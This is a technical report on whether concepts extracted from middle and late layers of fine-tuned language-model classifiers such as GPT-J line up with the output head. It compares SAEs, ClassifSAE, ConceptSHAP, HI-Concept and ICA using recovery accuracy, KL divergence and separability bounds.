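# Alignment between internal concepts and the output head in fine-tuned language models

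## Layers, concepts and output heads: the background

Researchers studying how a language model classifies texts can extract human-readable concepts from any of its layers. Concepts from a middle layer can be quite coherent, but they may preserve fewer of the model's predictions than concepts from a later layer.

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, observed this in GPT-J, an openly available model with six billion parameters, after fine-tuning it to detect offensive tweets. They tentatively suggest that the middle-layer concepts are "not yet tightly aligned with the output representation". "Aligned" can mean several things, and whether the suggestion is correct depends on which meaning is used. Distinguishing these meanings requires knowing what a layer contains and what the model's last step does with it.

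### From a tweet to a label

*TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of seven tweet classification tasks. Its offensive-language task has 11,916 training tweets and two labels. For example, the tweet "Are we all ready to sit and watch Indakurate Passcott play football?" has the label "non-offensive".

A tokenizer first cuts the tweet into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It splits an invented name like "Indakurate" into several tokens. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which has 4,096 numbers in GPT-J. Each of GPT-J's 28 layers revises every token's vector without changing its length. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

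The revisions are additions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_\ell$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's embedding and $u_k$ is what layer $k$ adds. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's hidden state to another's, and a feedforward part, which works on each token separately.

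Every layer adds to the same sum, so a middle layer and the final layer share one space of 4,096 dimensions, and it makes sense to compare directions in the two. However, the two layers may use the same direction for different purposes. Elhage and colleagues found that in large models the embeddings and the output step mostly involve a small fraction of the available dimensions. A middle layer can use the many other dimensions to store information for a later layer without immediately affecting the output.

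The model predicts the label from only one of its many hidden states. In GPT-J, a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token has access to the whole tweet, and the model uses that token's final hidden state for the prediction. BERT, an older and much smaller model from Google, lets every token draw on all the others, so the position of the token used for prediction matters less. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) therefore puts a special classification token at the start of every text and uses its final hidden state as a summary of the whole text.

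### The output head

The output head is the last linear map in the model. It turns the final hidden state into a score for each class or each token. Classifiers use one of two kinds of output head.

To fine-tune BERT for a classification task with $K$ labels, Devlin and colleagues add a new output head, a matrix with $K$ rows, each as long as a hidden state. In the smaller BERT model a hidden state has 768 numbers, so a two-label task adds 1,536 weights to a model of 110 million. Multiplying the classification token's final hidden state by each row gives one score per label. The rows are learned from scratch during fine-tuning, which also changes the hidden state they multiply. Devlin and colleagues say that this hidden state is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning. Even afterwards it is a bottleneck. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work showing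 that other tokens and intermediate layers hold useful context that it leaves out.

GPT-J and the Pythia models (a family of openly available models, some far smaller than GPT-J) keep the output head they were pretrained with. This head predicts the next token using an unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-J. Each row scores one token and is called that token's unembedding vector. To get a label from such a model, Le Bail and colleagues turn classification into text completion. Their prompt gives the text and then a numbered list of options, and the model completes it with a digit. For a news article, the options are 0 for World, 1 for Sports, 2 for Business and 3 for Sci/Tech. The football tweet uses the same template with two options.

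Scores become probabilities through the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, write it as follows, with $E_v$ for the unembedding vector of token $v$ and $h$ for the final hidden state:

$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{\exp(E_v \cdot h)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(E_{v'} \cdot h)}$$

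(In practice a model usually normalises $h$ just before this step.) When one compares two labels $A$ and $B$, the denominator cancels:

$$\log \frac{p(A \mid x)}{p(B \mid x)} = (E_A - E_B) \cdot h$$

So the choice between $A$ and $B$ depends on a single number, the extent of $h$ along the label-difference direction, $E_A - E_B$. Suppose the football tweet scores 2.0 for the "non-offensive" digit and 0.5 for the "offensive" one. The gap is 1.5, which gives probabilities of 82% and 18% between those two labels. Moving $h$ any distance at right angles to the label-difference direction doesn't change their ratio.

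In GPT-J, the labels are digits, so $E_A - E_B$ is the difference between the unembedding vectors of two digits. Pretraining shaped those vectors through every use of digits in ordinary text, which has no special connection to insults. There is therefore no obvious reason for a middle-layer concept of insulting language, however coherent, to point along the label-difference direction. Later layers have to convert "this is an insult" into "the answer is this digit".

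### Fine-tuning and soft prompts

Full fine-tuning continues a model's training on labelled examples and adjusts all of its weights. Devlin and colleagues did this with BERT, and Barbieri and colleagues did it with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Le Bail and colleagues fully fine-tuned BERT, DeBERTa-v3, two sizes of Pythia, and GPT-J.

For their two largest models, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they instead used soft-prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. This method freezes the model and learns only a short sequence of extra input vectors, which are placed alongside the embeddings of the real tokens. The vectors need not correspond to any words. Gradient descent adjusts them until the frozen model gives the right labels. Lester and colleagues found that this works about as well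 as tuning every weight in models with several billion parameters.

Le Bail and colleagues' results on offensive tweets roughly fit that, at least for one of the two models. Llama reached 80.1% accuracy with a soft prompt computed from 4,000 sentences, compared with 81.7% for the fully fine-tuned GPT-J after 30,000. Mistral reached 76.6%.

Models tuned by different methods can have similar accuracy but different geometry. Soft-prompt tuning changes the hidden states but leaves the layers and the unembedding vectors unchanged. In full fine-tuning, the layers may learn to produce hidden states that better match the unembedding vectors, and those vectors may also shift towards the hidden states.

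### Concepts as directions

The 4,096 numbers in a hidden state generally do not each stand for one thing. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a model represents more features than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over many of them. Researchers have therefore moved from studying single neurons to studying directions in the space of hidden states.

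A concept, in this literature, is a direction in the space of hidden states. Given a set of directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$, one rebuilds a hidden state as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{h} = b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

The weight $z_j$ is the activation of concept $j$ on the text, and $b$ is a constant offset. Concepts are given descriptions afterwards. Le Bail and colleagues gave GPT-4 the twenty sentences that most strongly activated each concept and asked for two keywords, so one direction in their news classifier got the name "Cybersecurity-Spam". The name summarizes example sentences and plays no part in the reconstruction, which uses only the vector.

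Infinitely many sets of directions could rebuild the same hidden states, so every extraction method needs a further assumption to choose among them. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose activations are statistically independent across texts. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires both the directions and their activations to be non-negative, so concepts can add up but never cancel. Because hidden states contain negative numbers, they must be shifted before NMF can be used. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) use both methods in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* and caution that independence, positivity and sparsity define coordinate systems but do not guarantee meaning.

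Sparsity is the assumption behind the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small network with one hidden layer, usually wider than the hidden state it takes in. Its encoder computes the activations and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the concept directions. Training minimises

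$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second is the sum of the activations, and penalising it pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\alpha$ gives fewer active concepts and a larger rebuilding error. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a TopK SAE on a BERT model that classifies news. The SAE expands each hidden state of 768 numbers into 6,144 features, of which at most 8 can be active for each token. One of these features activates on sports statistics.

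This training objective doesn't include the label, so reducing error counts equally whether or not the error is in a direction that affects the prediction. Le Bail and colleagues designed ClassifSAE, an SAE variant, with this in mind. They train a small classifier alongside the SAE to reproduce the language model's predicted labels from a subset of the activations, and they keep only that subset, about twenty concepts. They also train on the hidden state of a single token per text, the one whose final state goes into the output head, so that each concept describes a whole tweet rather than a single word.

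### Cutting the model in two

To find out whether a set of concepts captures what matters at some layer $\ell$, one can cut the model there:

$$f = f_{>\ell} \circ f_{\le \ell}, \qquad h_\ell = f_{\le \ell}(x)$$

The block $f_{\le \ell}$ contains everything up to and including layer $\ell$. The block $f_{>\ell}$ contains the remaining layers, output head included. One runs the first block on the tweet, swaps $h_\ell$ for its rebuilding $\hat{h}_\ell$, runs the second block, and compares the result with what the intact model gives. (The notation hides one complication: attention in the remaining layers also draws on the hidden states of the other tokens.)

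The crudest comparison is whether the predicted label stays the same, and the share of texts for which it does is the recovery accuracy. A finer one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the original probabilities $p$ and the new ones $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) uses it this way, on 10,000 tokens of web text, to check that sparse features keep the information relevant to the output.

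KL divergence and label agreement can rank the same rebuildings differently. If the football tweet goes from 82% to 60% non-offensive, the label stays the same and the divergence is about 0.11. If a borderline tweet goes from 52% to 48%, the label flips, but the divergence is only about 0.003. A drop in recovery accuracy at some layer could therefore come from large changes in the predicted probabilities or from small changes to many borderline predictions.

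A linear probe skips the remaining layers. The researcher collects hidden states at layer $\ell$, trains a linear classifier to predict the true labels from them, and tests it on held-out texts. Yang and colleagues use the accuracy of a logistic probe to measure separability, meaning how well a linear boundary can separate the classes. The direction the probe learns may be far from the label-difference direction, and a successful probe doesn't prove that the remaining layers use the information it found.

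### What "alignment" means here

In this report, "alignment" is a purely geometric term for how directions in a model's hidden-state space relate to its output scores. Most writing about AI uses the word for whether a model's goals or values match those of people, but a model with terrible values could still have a perfectly aligned concept in the geometric sense.

Direct alignment is agreement between a layer's hidden states or concepts and the output head's own directions, without any translation. Yang and colleagues measure it by how far the classes separate along the label-difference direction at each depth. Translated alignment is agreement with the output head after a fixed map converts the layer's hidden states or concepts to final-layer coordinates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* builds such a map by averaging, over a thousand prompts, how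 small changes at a layer shift the final hidden state. Downstream effect is how much changing a concept changes the output after the remaining layers have run. Bernas and colleagues test this by feeding altered hidden states through the rest of the model.

A concept can affect the output without being directly aligned with the output head. For example, a middle-layer direction for insults might be perpendicular to the difference between the output head's vectors for the two digits, but still determine the label because a later layer converts it into the right digit.

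## Recovery accuracy: do the concepts preserve the prediction?

Recovery accuracy is the share of predicted labels that survive the swap from original to rebuilt hidden states. For $N$ texts, it is

$$\mathrm{RAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max f_{>\ell}(h_{\ell,i}) = \arg\max f_{>\ell}(\hat h_{\ell,i})\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two labels agree and 0 if they differ. Suppose a classifier labels 700 of 1,000 tweets non-offensive and 300 offensive. After the swap, 660 of the 700 and 270 of the 300 keep their labels, so recovery accuracy is 930/1,000, or 93%.

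This calculation doesn't use the true labels. Suppose the intact classifier labels 820 of the tweets correctly. With two labels, each changed prediction either makes a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct. If the 70 changes include 35 of each kind, the classifier still labels 820 tweets correctly, so its accuracy is the same even though 7% of its decisions are different. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) defend comparing the model with itself. They point out that who later repaid doesn't matter if the question is whether an applicant's profession influences a model's loan decisions.

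A perfect rebuilding scores 100% at every layer, because $\hat h_\ell = h_\ell$ makes the two sides of the comparison identical. This is true even at the first layer, where the last token's hidden state contains very little information about the tweet as a whole. A low score therefore means that the rebuilding lost or distorted something that the remaining layers respond to, not just that the model hasn't computed the answer yet. A high score doesn't show that the concepts align directly with the output head, because the remaining layers may translate between them.

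At the other extreme, a rebuilding that always leads to "non-offensive" would score 70% here, the majority class's share of the predictions. A theorem of Feng and colleagues gives the same figure. Let $f(x)$ be $+1$ for an offensive prediction and $-1$ otherwise, and let $c(x)$ be $+1$ if a concept is present and $-1$ if it is absent. The best share of predictions that one can recover from this concept alone is

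$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v=\pm 1} \big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid c(x)=v]\,\big| \cdot P(c(x)=v)$$

If the concept is unrelated to the prediction, both conditional averages equal the overall average, $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, and the formula gives $0.5 + 0.2 = 70\%$. Suppose instead that the concept is informative. It is present in 250 tweets, of which the model classifies 225 as offensive, and absent from 750, of which the model classifies 75 as offensive. The averages are then $0.8$ and $-0.8$, and the formula gives 90%.

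A recovery accuracy of 93% is less impressive when always giving the same answer would score 70%. It closes 23 of the 30 points between a constant answer and a perfect reconstruction, or about 77% of the gap. On a balanced four-class news task, a constant answer would score only 25%, so the same 93% would close about 91% of the gap. In a model like GPT-J, the score possible without any information from the concepts may be higher than a constant answer's. If the researcher replaces only the last token's hidden state, attention in the remaining layers can recover some of the lost information from the other tokens.

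### From completeness to recovery accuracy

The measure descends from a completeness score that Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced along with a method now known as ConceptSHAP. They take the dot product of a hidden state with each concept direction and set low values to zero. A small network $g$ then maps these concept scores back to a hidden state, and the remaining layers turn that into a label. The completeness of the set is

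$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

$A_{\text{concepts}}$ is the accuracy with the best $g$ one can find, $A_{\text{model}}$ is the intact model's accuracy, and $A_{\text{chance}}$ is the accuracy of random guessing. All three are measured against the true labels. Yeh and colleagues found a completeness of 0.97 for four concepts in a small convolutional network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. This implies that the concepts gave about 89% accuracy.

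Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, kept the procedure but compared the rebuilt predictions with the model's own and dropped the correction for chance. This is the current form of recovery accuracy, which Le Bail and colleagues adopted for ClassifSAE. In the tweet example, where 35 answers were repaired and 35 spoiled, completeness would be a perfect 1.0, but recovery accuracy is 93% because the changes no longer cancel out. Without the correction for chance, however, scores are hard to compare between tasks with different class balances.

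*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) defines "completeness" differently, as a property of the smallest set of concepts that lets a new classifier built on them match the original model's performance.

### Why reconstruction error is a poor substitute

A reconstruction can be close to the original hidden state and still change the label. Suppose a final hidden state has two coordinates, $(10, 0.5)$, and the second is its component along the label-difference direction, where a positive value means "non-offensive". The reconstruction $(10, -0.1)$ flips the label with a squared error of only 0.36, while $(7, 0.5)$ keeps the label despite a squared error of 9. The same problem occurs at a middle layer, where the directions that affect the label depend on the remaining layers and can differ from text to text.

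Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, measured how much this matters in image classifiers. Their method adds a term to NMF, which ordinarily minimises only the squared error between the original activations $A$ and their rebuilding $UW^\top$:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UW^\top \rVert_F^2 + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_A \,\|\, p_{UW^\top}\big)$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_{UW^\top}$ are the class probabilities that the classifier gives for the original and rebuilt activations. For a ResNet-34 on a set of celebrity photographs, ICE, an earlier method based on plain NMF, had a squared error of 0.148 and a KL divergence of 0.212. FACE had a squared error of 0.375, about 2.5 times higher, but a KL divergence of 0.021, about ten times lower, so it copied the activations less accurately but preserved the classifier's output better.

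A small KL divergence also limits how many labels can flip. Pinsker's inequality, which Bhusal and colleagues use, bounds the total change in the probabilities:

$$\lVert p - q \rVert_1 \le \sqrt{2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

For an image with a divergence of 0.021, the absolute changes in probability across all classes add up to at most about 0.205. If the top label's probability exceeds the next highest by more than that, the prediction can't change. Squared error gives no such guarantee. CRAFT, another method based on plain NMF, kept only 40% of the predicted labels for images of trains.

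Setting the KL term's weight $\lambda$ too high made the concepts less faithful on the datasets with many classes. Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether the KL term makes the concepts easier or harder for people to understand. FACE also needs non-negative activations, so it doesn't transfer directly to transformers.

### High recovery with almost no impact

Recovery accuracy is a property of the whole set of concepts. It gives no credit or blame to any one of them. To measure a single concept's effect, one removes it from the rebuilding, usually by setting its activation to zero, and runs the remaining layers again. Writing $\hat h_{\setminus j}$ for the rebuilding without concept $j$, the label flips if

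$$\arg\max f_{>\ell}(\hat h) \ne \arg\max f_{>\ell}(\hat h_{\setminus j})$$

The flip rate starts from the full reconstruction, whereas recovery accuracy starts from the original hidden state. The flip rate also depends on which texts are counted. If a concept is active in 100 of 1,000 tweets and removing it flips the prediction for 20 of them, the flip rate is 2% over all tweets but 20% over those where the concept is active. Le Bail and colleagues report the second figure because the first would make every rare concept look unimportant.

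Feng and colleagues describe the contrast as one between sufficient and necessary concepts. In a classifier that detects members of the cat family, "cheetah" is sufficient for a positive answer but not necessary, since a lion would also get one. They show that the completeness score measures sufficiency.

Zhao and colleagues found that concepts can have one of the two properties and almost none of the other. They used each of five methods to extract ten concepts from the penultimate layer of several classifiers. The table gives their results for a six-layer transformer trained from scratch on IMDB reviews. The last column shows the average change in recovery accuracy, in percentage points, when one concept is removed.

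| Method | Recovery accuracy | Change after removing one concept |
|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 52.08% | 1.24 |
| k-means | 83.64% | 2.59 |
| PCA | 85.18% | 0.01 |
| ConceptSHAP | 84.36% | 1.30 |
| HI-Concept | 88.78% | 11.06 |

β-TCVAE, a kind of variational autoencoder, does little better than a coin toss on this two-class task. Principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions along which the hidden states vary most, recovers 85.18% of the predictions, yet removing one of its concepts changes that figure by 0.01 points. Label flips in opposite directions could cancel out in such an average, but that isn't the explanation, because the predicted probabilities barely move either. In BERT the pattern is similar. ConceptSHAP recovers 95.84% of the predictions on the same task, and removing a concept changes this by 0.06 points.

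Zhao and colleagues conclude that such concepts are correlated with the prediction but don't cause it. They compare the concepts to ice cream sales, which rise with sunburn because hot weather increases both. This is plausible, but removing a concept could also change little because another concept carries the same information.

Le Bail and colleagues showed the effect of such overlap in a Pythia model fine-tuned on news. They grouped concepts by the class on which each was most active, then removed a growing share of each group. At first, this reduced accuracy less for a plain SAE than for the other methods, but removing a whole group reduced it as much as with ClassifSAE. A test that removes one concept at a time can't distinguish a concept the model doesn't use from one that has a duplicate.

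The opposite problem also occurs. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model that answers "yes" when an odd number of $m$ independent concepts are present, each with probability one half. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess, so a set of $m-1$ concepts has a completeness of zero. To divide the credit within a set, they use the Shapley value from game theory:

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\big]$$

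This is the gain in completeness from adding concept $i$, averaged over all orders of adding the concepts. In the odd-number example, each concept gets $1/m$. Duplicate concepts share their credit equally instead of both scoring zero.

### What each method learns to preserve

The extraction methods differ in whether their training involves the remaining layers at all. This affects how one should read their recovery scores.

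ConceptSHAP trains the concept directions and the network $g$ together, so that the remaining layers give a high probability to the right label. A further term in the objective pulls each concept towards its nearest examples and pushes different concepts apart, to make them easier to interpret. Since the training objective is close to completeness, a good completeness score partly reflects successful training.

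HI-Concept, the method of Zhao and colleagues, keeps this design and replaces the label with the model's original output probabilities. It also penalises squared reconstruction error, and it adds a causal loss that rewards concepts whose removal changes the output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{causal}} = -\sum_{j}\sum_{x} \big|\, f_{>\ell}(\hat h) - f_{>\ell}(\hat h_{\setminus j}) \,\big|$$

The causal loss starts halfway through training, after the method has learned to rebuild the predictions. Zhao and colleagues tested each part of the method on BERT by leaving it out. Without the causal loss, recovery accuracy was 99.92%, and removing a concept changed it by 2.95 points. With the loss, recovery accuracy was 99.90% and the change was 10.54 points. Many sets of concepts therefore preserve the predictions about equally well, and the training objective affects how much each concept contributes to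 them. When Zhao and colleagues instead left out the term that preserves predictions, the change rose to 17.41 points but recovery accuracy fell to 68%, so those concepts have large effects in a rebuilt model that often disagrees with the original.

ClassifSAE does not run the remaining layers during training. Its SAE and the linear classifier that predicts the model's labels from a subset of the features share one loss:

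$$\mathcal{L} = 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + 1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

The classification term makes up most of the loss at the start of training. A reconstruction no better than the average hidden state has a scaled error of 1, which adds 0.01 to the loss, while a classifier that gives two labels equal probability adds about 0.69. The sparsity term discourages features from activating on more than a tenth of the texts. In a batch of 500 texts, it exempts each feature's 50 strongest activations and penalises the rest.

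This design trains quickly. For Llama on the news task, training took 14 minutes, compared with 46 for ConceptSHAP and 84 for HI-Concept, and Le Bail and colleagues expect the difference to grow at earlier layers, where more of the model remains to be run. But training differs from the recovery test in two ways. First, a linear classifier replaces the remaining layers during training, and it may not use the same information in the same way as they do. Second, training rebuilds the hidden state from all the active features, whereas the test keeps only the classifier's subset and sets the others to zero.

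The SAE's decoder makes both gaps worse. It learns only from the reconstruction part of the loss, so training does not account for how sensitive the remaining layers are to its errors. This may do little harm near the output, where few layers remain. At a middle layer, the classifier could reproduce every label while the remaining layers produce a different answer from the rebuilt hidden state. That would lower recovery accuracy even if the concepts contained all the information needed, so the mid-depth drop in GPT-J does not necessarily mean that the concepts lack this information.

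### The comparison at late layers

Le Bail and colleagues compared five methods on seven models and four datasets: AG News, IMDB, and TweetEval's offensive-language and sentiment tasks. Each method had to find 20 concepts. The concepts came from the last layer before the classification head in BERT and DeBERTa, and from the penultimate layer in the other five models.

They also wanted a measure of how coherent a concept is, and proposed ConceptSim. For each concept, a clustering step first splits the texts into those that activate it and those that don't. A separate sentence encoder $e$, unrelated to the classifier, then turns every activating text into a vector. ConceptSim is the average cosine similarity over all pairs from this set $S_j$:

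$$\mathrm{ConceptSim}(j) = \frac{1}{\binom{|S_j|}{2}} \sum_{\{s,s'\} \subseteq S_j} \cos\big(e(s), e(s')\big)$$

Texts resemble each other more in some datasets than in others, so Le Bail and colleagues also give a standardised version. A value of 0 means texts sharing a concept are no more alike than random pairs, and 0.4 means they are 0.4 standard deviations more alike.

The table below averages their results over the seven models. "Label flips" is the share of labels that change when a concept is removed from the texts where it is active, and "active on" is the average share of texts that activate a concept.

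| Method | Recovery accuracy | Label flips | ConceptSim (standardised) | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 98.2% | 3.1% | 0.02 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8% | 3.4% | 0.28 | 32% |
| HI-Concept | 99.2% | 21.0% | 0.12 | 51% |
| TopK SAE | 94.9% | 6.9% | 0.19 | 30% |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9% | 13.4% | 0.41 | 9% |

Recovery accuracy hardly separates good concepts from bad ones here. ICA preserves 98.2% of predictions, even though it learns from neither the labels nor the remaining layers and its concepts are no more coherent than random groups of texts. This is because, if every activation can take any value, the best reconstruction depends only on the space that the twenty directions span together. Rotating the directions within that space would replace every concept with a different one but leave recovery accuracy unchanged.

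In the five fully fine-tuned models, the twenty directions ICA chooses without using the output preserve over 99% of the predictions. In the two models with soft prompts, they preserve 96.7% (Mistral) and 93.6% (Llama). Full fine-tuning may concentrate the decision in a few prominent directions more than a soft prompt does. However, the soft-prompted models are also the largest of the seven and mostly the least accurate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tuning method.

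Causal effect and coherence trade off against each other. HI-Concept has the largest effects, as expected since its loss rewards them, but its concepts are less coherent than those of ConceptSHAP in every model. ClassifSAE has the most coherent concepts and the second-largest effects on average. The trade-off probably arises because the most effective direction is close to the class itself, and a class such as "offensive" covers texts on many subjects. HI-Concept's concepts are active on half of all texts, which fits this explanation.

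The definition of ConceptSim favours narrow concepts. A concept active on every text scores about 0, whatever it represents, and ClassifSAE's sparsity term keeps each concept active on only about a tenth of the texts. When Le Bail and colleagues switched ClassifSAE's components on and off, they found that most of the gain in coherence came from the sparsity term and most of the gain in causal effect from the joint classifier. ConceptSim also depends on how the sentence encoder measures similarity, so a real concept such as sarcasm could score poorly because it appears in tweets on different topics, such as football and politics.

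Results vary considerably around the averages, and GPT-J on offensive tweets, the case of most interest here, is one of the harder ones. ClassifSAE recovers 93.2% of the predictions at the penultimate layer, compared with 99.4% for the same model on news. ClassifSAE's raw ConceptSim is 0.238, against 0.204 for ICA, so the gain in coherence is small. The plain SAE recovers only 85.9% of the predictions, the lowest of the five methods, but has the highest flip rate, 17.5%, so a large effect from removing concepts does not show that the reconstruction was accurate.

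Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. Le Bail and colleagues used a single random seed, and they tuned each method for effect and coherence subject to keeping recovery above 80%. Recovery accuracy was therefore partly a condition for entering the comparison. (One entry still fell short: the plain SAE recovered 70.5% for Llama on tweet sentiment.)

### The same label from a different output

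*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) argues that tests of this kind have made many concept methods look more faithful than they are. The evidence comes from image classifiers, and part of it concerns the network $g$ that ConceptSHAP uses to turn concept scores back into a hidden state. Because $g$ has about a million adjustable weights, it may learn to produce the right answer from almost any input.

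In an experiment on a ResNet-50 network that classifies images of objects, ConceptSHAP's test recovered only 9% of the predictions when the concepts were the rows of the model's own output head, which should give a perfect explanation. It recovered 97.6% when the concepts were random directions. A test that rebuilds the hidden state without training a new network gave more sensible results, recovering 100% with the model's own directions and 3.3% with random ones.

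In the late-layer comparison, HI-Concept and ConceptSHAP both rebuild hidden states with a trained two-layer network, so part of their recovery may come from the network. ICA, the plain SAE and ClassifSAE use linear decoders that are not trained on the remaining layers' output, so their scores are arguably better evidence about the concepts.

Kumar and Ahuja also object to removing concepts, because setting an activation to zero may leave traces of the concept and can produce a hidden state that no real input would produce. The remaining layers behave unpredictably on such states. HI-Concept seems especially prone to this problem, since its training searches for directions whose removal has a large effect.

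Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), skips the rebuilding step. It predicts each class score as a weighted sum of the concept activations, weighting each concept by the importance the explanation assigns to it. It then compares the full set of scores and probabilities with the model's. An explanation can preserve most of the top labels and still have large errors by this measure. In the object task, ICE kept 98.9% of the top labels, but on average 63% of the probability was on the wrong classes. An SAE kept 99.2% of the labels, with 20% of the probability misplaced.

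The discrepancy can't be quite as large in a two-class task. If the predicted label stays the same, its probability was above 50% both before and after, so it changed by less than 50 percentage points. But the football tweet's fall from 82% to 60% non-offensive would still count as a perfect recovery.

Whether SURF is a fairer test depends on what the concepts are for. Kumar and Ahuja want an explanation that a person can follow from concepts to output, and for that purpose a complicated step in between is a defect. If the question is only whether the concepts retain the information behind a decision, the complexity of the remaining layers does not matter. SURF is limited to the final linear layer, and Kumar and Ahuja leave its extension to intermediate layers to future work. At a middle layer of GPT-J, one can already compare the full output probabilities by running the remaining layers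 and reporting KL divergence alongside recovery accuracy.

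## Direct alignment: separable classes and the directions the head reads

A model can have all the information it needs to label a text and still give the wrong label if its hidden states for the two classes differ in a direction that the output head doesn't use. Yang and colleagues made this measurable for in-context learning, in which a model with frozen weights gets a prompt containing a few labelled examples and a new text to label. For a film review, the prompt ends with "Sentiment:" and the model's next token is its answer, "positive" or "negative". They analysed the hidden state at the prompt's last token.

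### Separability limits accuracy

Take $n$ texts with labels $A$ and $B$ and hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$. The separability of the classes along a direction $u$ is

$$S(u) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{i \in A} \mathbb{1}[u \cdot h_i \ge 0] + \sum_{i \in B} \mathbb{1}[u \cdot h_i < 0]\Big)$$

This is the share of texts on the correct side of the flat boundary through the origin perpendicular to $u$. Maximum separability, $S^*$, is the highest value that any direction achieves, and $u^*$ is a direction that achieves it.

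Now apply the output head directly to these hidden states and count how often the correct label gets the highest score in the whole vocabulary. Yang and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Acc} \le S^*$$

Equality holds if the label-difference direction $E_A - E_B$ points the same way as $u^*$ and, on every text, one of the two labels outscores all other tokens.

The proof is short. If the vocabulary contained only the two labels, the head would choose $A$ exactly when $(E_A - E_B) \cdot h \ge 0$. Its accuracy would then be the separability along the label-difference direction, which can't exceed the separability along the best direction. Adding the rest of the vocabulary can only turn correct answers into wrong ones, when some other token outscores both labels. (The published proof has this last inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem holds.)

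The second condition is stricter than necessary. Each hidden state divides the possible directions into two halves, those that put it on the positive side and those that don't. The $n$ hidden states therefore divide the directions into finitely many regions, and $S(u)$ is constant within each region. So the label-difference direction only has to lie in the same region as $u^*$.

The theorem is also weaker in practice than it looks. Yang and colleagues evaluated at most 1,000 texts per dataset, in models whose hidden states have at least 2,048 dimensions. With fewer texts than dimensions, some direction will almost always separate the sample perfectly, even if the labels are random, so $S^*$ is 100% and the bound rules nothing out. It would be more useful to measure how well a boundary learned from some texts separates new ones.

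For $m$ labels, Yang and colleagues derive a similar bound from the separability of every pair:

$$\mathrm{Acc} \le \frac{1}{n(m-1)} \sum_{j<k} (n_j + n_k)\, S^*_{jk}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of texts with label $j$. This bound can be loose, because a text is classified correctly only if its label outscores every other label. With four equally common news topics and a separability of 97.7% for each pair, the bound is 97.7%. But each text has three other labels to outscore, and if the errors against each one fall on different texts, the total error is about 7%.

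### An example with two clusters

Suppose that each class forms a round Gaussian cluster with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The boundary lies halfway between the two centres, two standard deviations from each. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the line through the centres and the label-difference direction, and suppose no other token interferes. Along the label-difference direction, the centres are at $\pm 2\cos\theta$ and the standard deviation is still 1, so

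$$\mathrm{Acc} = \Phi(2\cos\theta)$$

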